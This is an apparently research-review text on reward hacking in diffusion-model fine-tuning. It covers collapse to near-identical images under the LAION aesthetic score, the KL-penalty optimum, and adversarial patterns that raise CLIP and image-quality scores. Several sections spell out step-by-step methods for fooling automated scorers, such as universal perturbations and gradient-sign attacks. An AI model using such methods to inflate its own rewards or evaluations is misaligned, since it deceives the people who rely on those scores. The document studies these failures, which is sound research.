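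The two positions fit together if each explains a different kind of damage. Maximising an average accounts for the loss of variety among seeds, and a reward that ignores the prompt accounts for the loss of content. One way to test this is to change the objective and keep the reward. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the advantage of being common. Under this rule the learner can settle where probabilities are proportional to rewards. They tried it on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. A standard method put most of its probability on one region, and the modified method recovered all four with the same reward. Applied to pictures, the theory predicts the following:

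| Training objective | Reward ignores the prompt | Reward depends on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | One picture for all prompts | One picture for each prompt |
| Probability proportional to reward | Varied pictures, unrelated to the prompt | Varied pictures, more often ones that suit the prompt |

The cell for varied pictures unrelated to the prompt matters most for aesthetic rewards. If p(x | c) is proportional to r(x), the distribution is the same for every prompt, so correcting the objective alone would give users random attractive pictures.

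Experiments with prompt-aware rewards support what this account says about variety. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium on PickScore and HPSv2. They then generated 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts and used DreamSim, a network tuned to human judgements of similarity, to measure the average difference between pictures for the same prompt. Training without a KL penalty reduced this difference by 40% to 49%, depending on the model, reward and algorithm. Both rewards take the prompt into account, so the loss of variety cannot come from a reward that ignores it. The pictures were still far from identical, which fits the doubts about whether training reaches the optimum.

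A reward can apparently depend on the prompt and still fail to preserve some of the content the prompt specifies. Jena and colleagues trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on the same two rewards, and the fine-tuned models consistently had lower CLIP scores for matching pictures to prompts than the base models. The pictures also became cartoonish and dreamlike, even when the prompt contained the word "photo". Suppose a reward is the sum of a score for looks and a score for matching the prompt. If the portrait gains 3 points for looks and loses only 1 for not being a bicycle, it is still the best answer to "a bicycle".

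Ignoring the prompt is a matter of degree, and the two causes reinforce each other. A reward that does not favour any particular content would do limited harm if training moved the model only slightly, because most of the base model's link between prompt and picture would survive. Content is lost completely when training also concentrates the model on the top score. For prompt-agnostic rewards, though, Clark and colleagues' diagnosis seems more useful, since no objective that depends only on r(x) can distinguish an image that matches the prompt from one that doesn't.

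### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty brings the prompt back in, by way of the base model. For one prompt c, the penalised objective is

Σₓ p(x | c)·r(x) − β·Σₓ p(x | c)·log[ p(x | c) / p_base(x | c) ]

The sum multiplied by β is the KL divergence from the base model. It is zero if the fine-tuned model produces pictures with the same probabilities as the base model, and it grows as the fine-tuned model favours pictures that the base model rarely produces. The best distribution follows in four steps, which *Beyond the Dirac Delta* sets out for any reward:

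1. Combine the two sums and take out a factor of −β. Inside the sum, each p(x | c) now multiplies log[p(x | c) / p_base(x | c)] − r(x)/β.
2. Because r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), this equals log[p(x | c) / (p_base(x | c)·exp(r(x)/β))].
3. The values p_base(x | c)·exp(r(x)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their total Z(c) and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution p*(x | c).
4. The objective is now β·log Z(c) − β·KL(p ‖ p*). The model's choice of p has no effect on Z(c), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the best choice is p = p*.

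The result is

p*(x | c) ∝ p_base(x | c) · exp(r(x)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Korbak and Perez interpret this kind of formula as a Bayesian update, in which the base model is the prior belief and the reward supplies the evidence. With an aesthetic reward the evidence is the same for every prompt. Any difference in how the model treats a bicycle and a cake has to come from the prior, p_base(x | c).

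The formula becomes easier to use for two pictures at a time, because Z(c) cancels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, base their analysis on this comparison:

p*(x | c) / p*(y | c) = [ p_base(x | c) / p_base(y | c) ] · exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β )

If x and y have the same score, the exponential equals 1 and their odds stay as they were in the base model, whatever the value of β. So among pictures with equal scores, the optimal model keeps the base model's bias toward those that match the prompt. Shuffling pictures among prompts now also lowers the objective, because the base model would rarely produce a picture of a cake when the prompt asks for a bicycle.

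Fine-tuning can still lead a model to produce attractive pictures of the wrong thing. Suppose the prompt is "a bicycle" and the base model almost always produces bicycles, all with the same score. The odds of it producing an unrelated painting are 1 to 10,000, and the painting scores 3 points more. At β = 1, the higher score multiplies those odds by e³, about 20, which makes them roughly 1 to 500. At β = 0.2, it multiplies them by e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, and the model usually produces the painting.

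| β | Paintings among the outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 0.4 | 15% |
| 0.33 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 99.7% |

The threshold is near β = 0.33 because a model that always produced the painting would gain 3 points of reward and incur a penalty of β times ln(10,000), or about 9.2β. The two are equal at β = 3/9.2. A three-point gap is large but plausible. LAION's largest aesthetic subset accepted pictures scoring 4.5 or higher, and Clark and colleagues report that DDPO reached an average of 7.4 after scoring 50,000 pictures.

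The favoured picture would take over at different values of β for different prompts. If its base odds were 1 to 100 for the prompt "an oil painting", the change would come near β = 0.65, while for a prompt with base odds of 1 to a million it would come near 0.22. Gradually lowering the penalty should therefore affect the prompts closest to the favoured picture first, so a check on a few unusual prompts could miss the start of the collapse. β also means little without the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

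Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the base model gives every output some probability, the penalised optimum does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the penalised objective itself often produces collapse, because probabilities depend exponentially on reward. At β = 0.001, a value they use as an example, a score advantage of 0.01 multiplies one image's odds over another by about 22,000.

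Both results are mathematically correct, but the guaranteed non-zero probability can be too small to matter in practice. In the example, bicycles still make up 0.3% of the outputs at β = 0.2, so a user who asked for ten pictures would probably see no bicycles. The distribution strictly becomes a single picture only in the limit as β approaches zero, and only if there is a unique top-scoring picture that the base model could produce.

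The formula describes the best possible distribution under the penalty, but training can end somewhere worse. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* traces one cause to the fact that, during training, the penalty acts only through pictures the current model generates. Suppose a run has gone too far and every picture in a batch is the painting. At β = 1, bicycles would be better, because the painting's penalty far outweighs its extra 3 points. But every picture in the batch has the same score and the same penalty, so none is better than the average, and the batch contains no bicycle for the update to make more likely.

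## Fine-tuning runs that ended in near-identical images

Training can stop well short of the best possible score, so only experiments can show whether single-image collapse happens in practice. The main demonstrations with the LAION aesthetic predictor date from 2023 and 2024 and used early versions of Stable Diffusion, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers mostly wanted to show that their training methods worked, and they described the collapse briefly, as a side effect, leaving out many details a reader would want.

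### Two runs on the names of 45 animals

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the DDPO run that turned lifelike animals into artistic drawings. Each prompt was only the name of one of the 45 animals, which included cats, wolves, hedgehogs and kangaroos. Scores also rose for 38 animals not on the list and, to a lesser degree, for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and coffee cups.

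A bug in the aesthetic reward code made the scores first published for this run unreliable. Black re-ran the experiments for Clark and colleagues, who wanted to compare DDPO with DRaFT. The score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries (one image each) comes from the corrected run.

One smaller result comes from the middle of a run, although it may predate the correction. Black and colleagues generated 50 pictures for the prompt "wolf" with the base model and 50 with a model that had trained for 20,000 queries. The average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63. The standard error was 0.03 for both sets, which for 50 pictures means that individual scores typically differed from the average by about 0.2. Identical pictures would all have scored the same, so the model was probably still drawing different wolves at this stage.

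The sample pictures that Black and colleagues published do not show how training ended. For each method, they inspected the saved versions of the model and took samples from the last one before it began to deteriorate. Their project page says that on all the objectives, the model "eventually destroys any meaningful image content", but it illustrates this only with pictures from two runs, one that rewarded small files and one that rewarded large files. For the aesthetic run they give only that sentence, which could describe anything from a repeated portrait to coloured noise.

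Clark and colleagues did describe the later stage. They used the same base model and 45 prompts, but their set-up differed in most other respects.

| Setting | DDPO | DRaFT |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | The whole denoising network | Rank-8 LoRA corrections to it |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |
| Pictures per update | 64 | 4 |
| Updates | About 780 | 2,000 |
| Pictures generated | 50,000 | 8,000 |
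| Sampling steps | 50 | 50 |
| Guidance weight | 5 | 7.5 |
| Training time | About 4 hours on a TPU pod | About 1.5 hours on four TPU chips |

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and the guidance weight sets how strongly the sampler exaggerates the prompt's influence on the picture. TPUs are Google's chips for machine learning. (The DDPO figures for updates, pictures and time are for a run of 50,000 queries.)

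Clark and colleagues report that the pictures improved at first, but that the methods "eventually collapsed to producing very similar high-reward images". They don't say at which step the collapse happened or what score the repeated pictures had.

A rough calculation suggests that the DRaFT run went much further past DDPO's result than the number of pictures implies. If DRaFT's speed advantage of more than 200 times counts reward queries, as the DRaFT paper's plot of sample efficiency suggests, it needed fewer than 250 queries to reach a score of 7.4. At four pictures per step, that is about 60 of the 2,000 steps. The remaining 1,900 or so could only push the score higher. This would explain why the DDPO paper shows attractive drawings and the DRaFT paper shows a collapse, even if both methods eventually lead to the same result.

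Their comparison also included ReFL, and the remark about collapse may cover it, since it refers to "the methods" in general. However, the version of ReFL in their published algorithm leaves out the original's extra training on captioned pictures, so its collapse would be weak evidence that the original collapses too.

### Collapse with millions of prompts

A 2024 run makes it less likely that the collapse came from the narrow training set of 45 prompts, all naming animals. In *TextCraftor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a collection of more than ten million prompts. They ran 10,000 steps on 64 GPUs with four pictures per GPU, or 2.56 million pictures in all.

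Li and colleagues also trained a different part of Stable Diffusion, the text encoder, which turns the prompt into lists of numbers. They sent the reward gradient back into the text encoder alone and kept the denoising network, which uses those numbers as it cleans up the picture, fixed. When the aesthetic score was the only reward, the model scored very high but tended to produce a specific image that the reward model rated highly. The same happened with PickScore, even though PickScore takes the prompt into account. HPSv2, the other prompt-aware reward they tried, was less prone to this collapse. They attribute the collapse to reward models trained on too little carefully labelled data to evaluate a wide range of prompts.

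That explanation doesn't fit the aesthetic predictor, which would ignore the prompt however many ratings it had learned from.

The denoising network was fixed in this run, so it must already have been able to draw the favoured image when given suitable input. Training only had to change the text encoder's output, and the simplest route to collapse would be for the encoder to produce roughly the same output for every prompt. It seems less likely that this would also make every seed produce the same picture. An ordinary prompt gives different pictures with different seeds, and an unusual encoder output would probably do so too, unless it were extreme enough to outweigh the effect of the starting noise.

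To prevent the collapse, Li and colleagues added a second reward for matching the prompt, which they call the CLIP constraint:

R_CLIP = cos( I(x), T_φ(c) )

Here I(x) is the CLIP embedding of the picture, T_φ(c) is the text encoder's embedding of the prompt, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The total reward is a weighted sum of this CLIP term and the others, and the CLIP term always has a positive weight. A portrait returned for "a bicycle" now loses points because its embedding is far from the prompt's.

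The constraint could fail in principle, because φ, the weights of the text encoder, is what is being trained. Training can therefore raise R_CLIP by making the picture fit the prompt or by moving the prompt's embedding towards the picture. If the encoder gave every prompt the embedding of the favourite portrait, the model could produce only that portrait and still satisfy the constraint. In practice, the constraint prevented collapse with all three rewards, but it also limited the gain in score. On 1,632 varied test prompts, constrained training on the aesthetic reward raised the average aesthetic score only from 5.26 to 5.52.

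Li and colleagues also varied the weights in runs that combined the CLIP term with all three rewards. The table's rows are in order of aesthetic score.

| CLIP weight | Aesthetic weight | Other rewards | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | Standard weights | 6.09 | 0.295 |
| 100 | 3 | HPSv2 weight doubled | 6.40 | 0.271 |
| 100 | 3 | PickScore weight doubled | 6.68 | 0.262 |
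| 100 | 6 | Standard weights | 7.17 | 0.239 |

Across the four runs, the match between picture and prompt falls each time the aesthetic score rises. This is what one would expect if the aesthetic score pulls pictures away from their prompts and the CLIP term pulls them back, but four runs are few, and the weights of the other rewards also changed. An average similarity can't show whether all the pictures drifted a little from their prompts or some lost their subject entirely.

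The fine-tuned encoder can be used for only some of the 25 sampling steps, with the original encoder used for the rest. When Li and colleagues used the fine-tuned encoder for 15 steps, the aesthetic score was 6.53 and HPSv2, which takes the prompt into account, was 0.283. Using it for all 25 steps raised the aesthetic score slightly, to 6.58, but lowered HPSv2 to 0.272, erasing most of its gain over the base model's 0.270.

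### The fastest reported collapse

*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives the most literal account of single-image collapse. Its method, AlignProp, trains LoRA corrections to Stable Diffusion 1.5 by sending the reward gradient back through the sampling steps. When the gradient went through all the steps, the model collapsed within two epochs (normally two passes through the training prompts) and "consistently generated the same image" whatever the prompt.

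It is less certain that the aesthetic score caused the collapse. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on several rewards, including the aesthetic score and a human preference model, and they describe the collapse without saying which reward they were using. But their formulas define the reward as a function of the image alone, which would fit the aesthetic predictor.

Exploding gradients could also explain the near-identical images. In the aesthetic runs of Clark and colleagues, results got worse once the gradient passed through more than ten steps, even though they limited its size. A few oversized updates could damage a model so badly that it returned the same picture for every prompt, even if that picture scored poorly. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the collapse to over-optimisation of the reward, but they don't report the repeated image's score. A high score would point to reward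 hacking and a low one to a broken model.

The images did not become near-identical when the gradient passed through a randomly chosen number of the 50 steps each time. This is consistent with both explanations, because shorter paths keep the gradients smaller and also slow the climb towards the highest scores.

### One picture or one style

Published descriptions differ on how alike the final images were, even within one paper. Clark and colleagues describe "very similar" images in their main account, "a certain high-reward image" a page later, and a collapse to a single image in the appendix. Very similar images could still show 45 recognisable animals in the same pose and evening light, whereas single-image collapse would mean that prompts for a duck and a shark produce the same creature, or no creature at all.

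Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL with DRaFT, using LoRA corrections and 50,000 prompts. They report severe mode collapse, meaning that the model produces only a few of the pictures it could produce before. In their example, six seeds for an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn gave high-scoring pictures with hardly any variation in pose or background. This shows that a model can produce nearly identical pictures while still responding to the prompt. The result also adds to the evidence that LoRA gives little protection, but it isn't evidence about the LAION score, because the rewards were PickScore and HPSv2.

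The accounts can be compared on two separate points: whether different prompts brought the same picture, and whether different seeds did.

| Run | Across prompts | Across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO, aesthetic score | Different animals in the published drawings | Scores for "wolf" still varied after 20,000 queries |
| DRaFT, aesthetic score | Very similar pictures | Apparently very similar pictures |
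| TextCraftor, aesthetic score alone | A tendency towards a specific image | Not stated |
| AlignProp, gradient through all steps | The same image | Implied by "consistently" |
| Jena and colleagues, PickScore or HPSv2 | No report of one image for all prompts | Very similar pictures |

The entry for DRaFT across seeds is an inference. Clark and colleagues tried a diversity term meant to make images differ "for different prompts and noise samples", which suggests that the images had stopped varying with either.

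Only Jena and colleagues quantified the loss of diversity. They generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and measured how much of the base model's range the fine-tuned models still covered. For the aesthetic runs, the evidence is sample images and the accompanying text. Samples from different stages of training can show a model changing, but a small selection can't show how often the animal disappears or whether an unusual seed would still produce a different image.

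One could settle this fairly simply by generating many pictures for each animal prompt and measuring whether a wolf picture and a duck picture are as alike as two wolf pictures. If they are, the prompt no longer matters. A program that recognises animals could then check whether each picture still shows the right one. None of the published accounts of the aesthetic runs reports such a measurement.

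Different laboratories' results seem to have moved in the same stylistic direction, though it is even harder to say whether they arrived at the same final picture. Black and colleagues got artistic drawings. Clark and colleagues searched for the prompt that would earn the highest aesthetic score without any fine-tuning, and the best one described a beautiful oil painting of the animal with cinematic lighting at golden hour. Li and colleagues found that their reward-tuned models tended to produce artistic, sharp and colourful pictures, although they said this of several rewards together. The similarity in style is unsurprising because all of them used the same predictor, which has a single direction of improvement.

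Runs can arrive at a similar style without producing the same image. Two runs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 should in theory have the same optimum, but they can stop at different high-scoring images before reaching it. The published accounts do not compare the final images from repeated runs of one method or from different methods.

So far there is good evidence that outputs within a run fall into a narrow range, but almost none for one universal winning image. A later paper by Chen, Hu and colleagues, *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, describes models that converge on narrow, high-scoring outputs, such as a single style or general overexposure. This looser description fits these runs fairly well.

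### What the 45 prompts may have contributed

The animal list probably made convergence easier. A prompt such as "wolf" doesn't specify the setting, light, medium or number of animals, so the model can make these the same in every image without contradicting the prompt. For example, it can paint a wolf for one prompt and a duck for another, both at the same sunset. With a prompt such as "a plain pencil sketch of two wolves in an office", the same change of style would contradict the prompt almost at once.

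The prompts are also alike. Most probably lead the base model to draw one animal in the middle of the frame, so an update that raises the score for one animal is likely to raise it for the rest. Repetition adds to this effect, since a DDPO run of 50,000 pictures uses each animal about 1,100 times and the DRaFT run used each about 180 times. Animal pictures may also start with higher aesthetic scores. The base model's wolves averaged 5.95, while the pictures Li and colleagues made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 1,632 varied prompts averaged 5.26.

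The collapse can happen without a short list of prompts, because the text encoder collapsed with more than ten million to draw on. It is still unclear whether varied prompts delay the collapse. Li and colleagues used 320 times as many pictures as Clark and colleagues, but they also trained different weights with a much lower learning rate, so the two runs can't be compared directly. Testing this would require several runs that differed only in their prompts.

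Training on a narrow list of prompts may also limit how far the damage spreads. Li and colleagues tested a DDPO model trained on the aesthetic score on their 1,632 prompts. It averaged 5.14, slightly below the 5.26 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without fine-tuning. Training therefore did not raise the score on these longer and more varied prompts, although Black and colleagues had seen gains on the names of everyday objects. The comparison is not clean, since Black and colleagues started from version 1.4 and stopped early, and the bug may have affected the model that Li and colleagues tested. But it suggests that a run's effect on one-word animal prompts is a poor guide to its effect on other prompts.

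## High scores from noise, artifacts and adversarial patterns

The collapsed models seem mostly to have repeated attractive pictures. A picture that people would not find attractive can also score highly. An adversarial pattern is texture, noise or colour that raises a reward model's score without making the picture look better to people.

Given the prompt "a bicycle", a model might return a portrait in golden light that scores 7. People who saw the portrait without the prompt would probably like it too, so the score is reasonable as a measure of looks, but the reward doesn't account for what the user requested. Another model might return a photo of a bicycle with a faint coloured grain over it, which also scores 7 although people prefer the photo without the grain. This picture fits the prompt, but its score is too high for how it looks. Asking people to rate both pictures without the prompt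 would distinguish the two cases. Checking for a bicycle as part of the reward would detect the problem with the portrait but not the added grain.

Many real pictures fall between good images and adversarial patterns. A little more saturation improves most photographs, but a lot makes them garish. If a score keeps rising with saturation, it matches image quality only up to a point, and there is no sharp line where the extra colour becomes an adversarial pattern.

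### How tiny changes add up

The gradient of the score contains one number gᵢ for each pixel value, the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. For small changes δᵢ,

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

If each value can move by at most ε, the score rises most when every value moves by ε in the direction of its gradient gᵢ. The gain is ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, so it grows with the number of values.

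CLIP ViT-L/14 takes in images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 values. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1 and the score's gradient with respect to each value has an average size of 0.001 (an invented figure). If each value changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the average change adds only 0.00001, but together the changes add about 1.5 points. That would raise the average score of the DDPO base model's wolf images from 5.95 to about 7.45. Most people wouldn't notice the change in the images, since 0.01 is only about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

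Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. About half of its changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The net change is typically 0.00001 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.004 points. A scorer can therefore be stable under ordinary camera noise but still vulnerable to an adversarial pattern that is no stronger than the noise.

The formula is accurate only for small changes, so practical attacks work in rounds. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker computes the gradient, moves every pixel value a little in the direction of the gradient's sign, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats from the altered picture.

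Taylor and colleagues describe the part of the aesthetic predictor after CLIP as linear layers, so a weakness of this kind would have to come from CLIP. There is good evidence that CLIP has it. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) tested a smaller version, CLIP ViT-B/32, as a measure of how well pictures match a text. An attack that changed each value by at most 2/255 raised the scores of bad pictures and lowered those of good ones. Under this attack, CLIP scored pure noise above pictures that an editing program had made to fit the text. Even without an attack, mixing random noise into the good pictures raised their CLIP scores up to a point.

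*FoCLIP* (2025) raised CLIP's text-match score by an average of 27.3% while trying to keep the pictures presentable. Converting the altered pictures to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2%, compared with 8.5% for the originals, so the high scores depended heavily on colour. Both results concern text matching, so although they make a similar weakness in the aesthetic score likely, they don't measure it.

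### What fine-tuning can reach

Reward backpropagation follows the gradient gᵢ itself, so it has direct access to patterns of this kind.

Policy-gradient methods compare the scores of finished pictures and never compute gᵢ, so a faint pattern is hard to detect. In the DDPO experiments, scores for "wolf" typically differed from the average by about 0.2. In the invented example, random noise moves the score by 0.004, a fiftieth of that, so differences in score within a batch would mostly reflect composition and style. The average update still follows the gradient of J, and a long enough run could build up a pattern, but much more slowly.

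The image model limits both kinds of training. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates a compressed picture of 16,384 numbers, which its decoder expands to 786,432 pixel values. Neither Black and colleagues nor Clark and colleagues trained the decoder. Most possible pixel patterns therefore cannot appear in the output, and shrinking the picture for CLIP blurs some of the finest texture that does appear. The rest of the network starts out as a model of ordinary pictures and uses the same weights for all of them. A single pattern that works on every picture would be easier for it to learn than a different pattern for each, which it would have to compute from the picture's content.

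In a deliberate attack of this kind, one of the DRaFT experiments, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that ResNet-50, a network that names the object in a picture, would label its bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures, so the reason for the wrong label was visible in the picture. This may be how an adversarial pattern looks when the image model limits it, but ResNet-50 is known to rely on texture, and another network might have led to a different result.

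Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking under backpropagation as a form of adversarial attack. They measured what they call reward sharpness:

S = average of [ r(x) − lowest r(x + δ) for any small change δ ]

A large sharpness, S, means that a slight change, chosen to do the most harm, would remove much of the score. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on the prompt-aware reward HPSv2 and measured S during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with held-out PickScore and −0.67 with held-out ImageReward, where −1 would be a perfect inverse linear relationship. This fits the adversarial explanation, but anything that changes steadily during training would also produce such a correlation. Held-out scores also improved when the researchers trained on a smoothed version of the reward, which is better evidence.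 They didn't test an aesthetic reward.

### Rewarding files that do not compress

The clearest cases of fine-tuning that ended in noise come from a reward for large JPEG files. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks and stores each one as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, dropping fine detail where it is weak. So speckle that changes from pixel to pixel, called high-frequency noise, takes up much more space than a clear sky.

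Black and colleagues used DDPO to train on this reward, with the names of all 398 animals in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as prompts. The pictures first developed sharp edges and high-frequency noise. With further training, they became noise with no recognisable content.

Clark and colleagues needed a reward with a usable gradient, so they wrote a differentiable version of JPEG. It compressed each picture to a quarter of its size, restored it and measured the squared difference from the original. Rewarding a large difference produced pictures with fine detail in both subject and background. With too much training, strong texture dominated the pictures and they lost much of their meaning, though at least one, of an octopus with more than eight arms, kept some of its content.

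The scores here were correct, because noise does make large files. The runs show that a fine-tuned model can produce noise when the reward for it is high enough, despite the frozen decoder and the base model's tendencies.

They also show that policy gradients can produce noisy images without using the reward's gradient. Any speckle makes a file larger, so grainier pictures score higher, and training can build on that difference from the first batch. This doesn't contradict the argument about faint patterns, because an adversarial pattern against a neural network must have the right sign in thousands of places before it raises the score much.

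### One pattern for many pictures

Much of the direct evidence on how scorers can be fooled comes from video engineering. A no-reference quality metric is a program that scores a picture or video frame without comparing it to an original, usually for faults such as blur and compression damage. Like the aesthetic predictor, it receives only the picture. Developers who want their video software to do well in comparisons have a reason to raise these scores artificially.

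Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022), in *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, looked for a single pattern that would raise a metric's score on any picture. They treated the pattern p, a square of 256 by 256 pixels, as if it were the weights of a network:

1. Add p to a batch of eight photographs.
2. Let the metric score the results.
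3. Adjust p to raise the scores, keeping each of its values between −0.1 and 0.1.
4. Repeat, going through 10,000 photographs five times.

They repeated the square pattern to cover larger pictures and multiplied it by a constant to adjust its strength. Their main example was PaQ-2-PiQ, a metric trained on human ratings between 0 and 100. They tested the finished pattern on 200 photographs not used to make it, and compared it with a slower attack that computed a new pattern for each photograph.

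| Strength | Average gain, one fixed pattern | Average gain, a new pattern for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2 | 28.2 |
| 0.04 | 17.1 | 39.9 |
| 0.1 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| 0.2 | 60.9 | 69.1 |
| 0.6 | 79.1 | 77.8 |

Averaged across all the strengths tested, the fixed pattern achieved about 70% of the slower attack's gain. It took 2 seconds, while the slower attack took 32 minutes on a graphics processor. The columns are only roughly comparable because the slower attack, as described, had a limit on its mean squared error. An error of 0.02 would allow typical changes of about 0.14, far more than a pattern of strength 0.02 makes.

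Strong versions of the pattern were easy to see and made the pictures worse. Shumitskaya and colleagues made the pattern almost invisible by applying it more strongly where the picture already had high contrast, and the score still went up.

A universal pattern can exist only if the gradients for different pictures have something in common. One method in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* computes a one-step pattern for each of many pictures and averages them. If the gradients were unrelated, the average would be close to zero. Shumitskaya and colleagues suspect that convolutional metrics, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, have a general direction of rising scores. A universal pattern is the worrying case for fine-tuning, because a network with one set of weights could learn to add one texture to everything it draws. CLIP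 ViT-L/14 is a transformer, not a convolutional network, so it is unclear how well the finding carries over to the aesthetic predictor.

In a test on 20 compressed videos, trained patterns raised the scores of four out of seven metrics (PaQ-2-PiQ, Linearity, VSFA and MDTVSFA) but not those of KonCept512, SPAQ and NIMA. Close agreement with human ratings did not protect a metric. MDTVSFA had the highest correlation with those ratings on one benchmark, 0.94, yet its scores were among the easiest to raise. The patterns failed against NIMA, which had a correlation of 0.85.

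Researchers also use NIMA to score aesthetics. *MediaEval 2019* (2019) altered photographs so that a classifier could no longer recognise the type of place they showed. One kind of alteration all but ruined the pictures' appeal, yet NIMA's average score fell only from 4.26 to 3.98. So a scorer can resist a pattern designed to raise its score and still barely penalise noise. An optimiser that added grain for some other reason would lose almost none of its score.

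A metric that resists one fixed pattern may still be fooled by patterns tailored to each picture. *Fast Adversarial CNN-based Perturbation Attack on No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023) points out that a universal pattern does not depend on the picture it is added to, and proposes a network that produces a suitable pattern for each picture in one pass. According to *Robustness as Architecture* (2025), this attack succeeds more often and leaves the pictures looking better. The attack shows that a neural network can learn to produce such patterns, and an image model that learned to do so would be a more serious problem than one that tiled a texture over everything.

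The closest match to the LAION predictor is an earlier network from *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction* (Murray and Gordo, 2017). Murray and Gordo trained it to predict how voters would spread their scores from 1 to 10, using AVA, a collection of contest photographs that later supplied much of the LAION predictor's training data. They then gave each test photograph a slightly better set of scores as a target and changed the pixels by gradient descent until the prediction came closer to it.

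Invisible changes could raise the predicted average by as much as one point, sometimes more, on most photographs. The network's mean squared error of 0.279 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5, so an invisible change could shift the score by twice that. Lowering a score was easier and took fewer steps. The largest changes often fell on faces, foreground objects and areas in focus, which suggests that the attack worked partly through features that also matter for real quality.

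Murray and Gordo concluded that aesthetic models are "somewhat vulnerable". That seems too mild for a model used as a reward, since a gain of one point is larger than the 0.7 that DDPO gained on "wolf" in 20,000 queries. But the scales differ, and their attack could set every pixel freely, which an image model cannot do.

### High scores from a frozen model

Fine-tuning isn't necessary for reward hacking. A program can leave all the weights alone and adjust the starting noise instead:

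z ← z + α · ∇_z r(x₀)

Here z is the noise, x₀ is the picture the model makes from it, and α is the step size. The model generates the picture again after each step. The method changes one picture at a time and leaves the model as it was. The base model could therefore already produce any bad picture the method finds, but only from a very unusual draw of noise.

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, did this with FLUX, a newer model that they ran in a single step. They optimised its noise, which consists of 65,536 numbers, for 500 rounds on the LAION aesthetic score, using the animal prompts from DDPO. They checked the pictures with two held-out scores, HPSv2 and ImageReward. With nothing to restrain the noise, the aesthetic score rose while both held-out scores steadily fell, and cartoon-like artifacts appeared.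 The held-out scores also depend on the prompt, so they could have fallen because the pictures got worse, fit the prompt less well, or both. The artifacts suggest that at least part of the fall came from a loss of quality.

They attribute the damage to noise that no longer looks random. FLUX was trained only with noise in which each number is drawn independently from a bell curve. Optimisation can produce noise whose values have the right range but are arranged too regularly, and the model turns that regularity into something visible. To demonstrate this, they started from a checkerboard and tried several existing penalties that depend only on the values. The checkerboard was still there after 10,000 rounds. Their own penalty also uses the noise's power spectrum, which measures the strength of its coarse and fine waves and makes regular patterns easy to detect. With this penalty, the aesthetic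 score and both held-out scores ended higher than with any alternative they tested.

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They mainly compared their method with Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which adjusts the starting noise and the fresh noise added at every later step. Over 100 steps, DNO adjusts about 1.6 million numbers, twice the number of pixel values in the finished picture. They ran each method on the names of the 45 animals and had GPT-4o, a language model that can also judge pictures, compare the results with the base model's.

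| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIP match with prompt | Preferred to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.37 | Not reported | – |
| Best of 50 ordinary pictures | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

DNO scored 9.04, far above the 6.11 from picking the best of 50 ordinary pictures for each animal and the 7.4 at which the corrected DDPO run stopped. If the score still measured what it measures for ordinary photographs, DNO's pictures should have won nearly every comparison. They won 42%, which would be 19 of 45 animals and is not clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

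Zhai and colleagues describe the images produced by unrestrained optimisation as often high in contrast, oversaturated or unnatural. Some also lost the subject, such as DNO's high-scoring picture for "generate an image of a fly", which contained no fly. An adversarial gain and an off-prompt picture can therefore occur in the same run, and even in the same image. With a simpler reward for darkness, DNO's pictures turned almost completely black and lost details that the prompt had asked for, such as a white cat.

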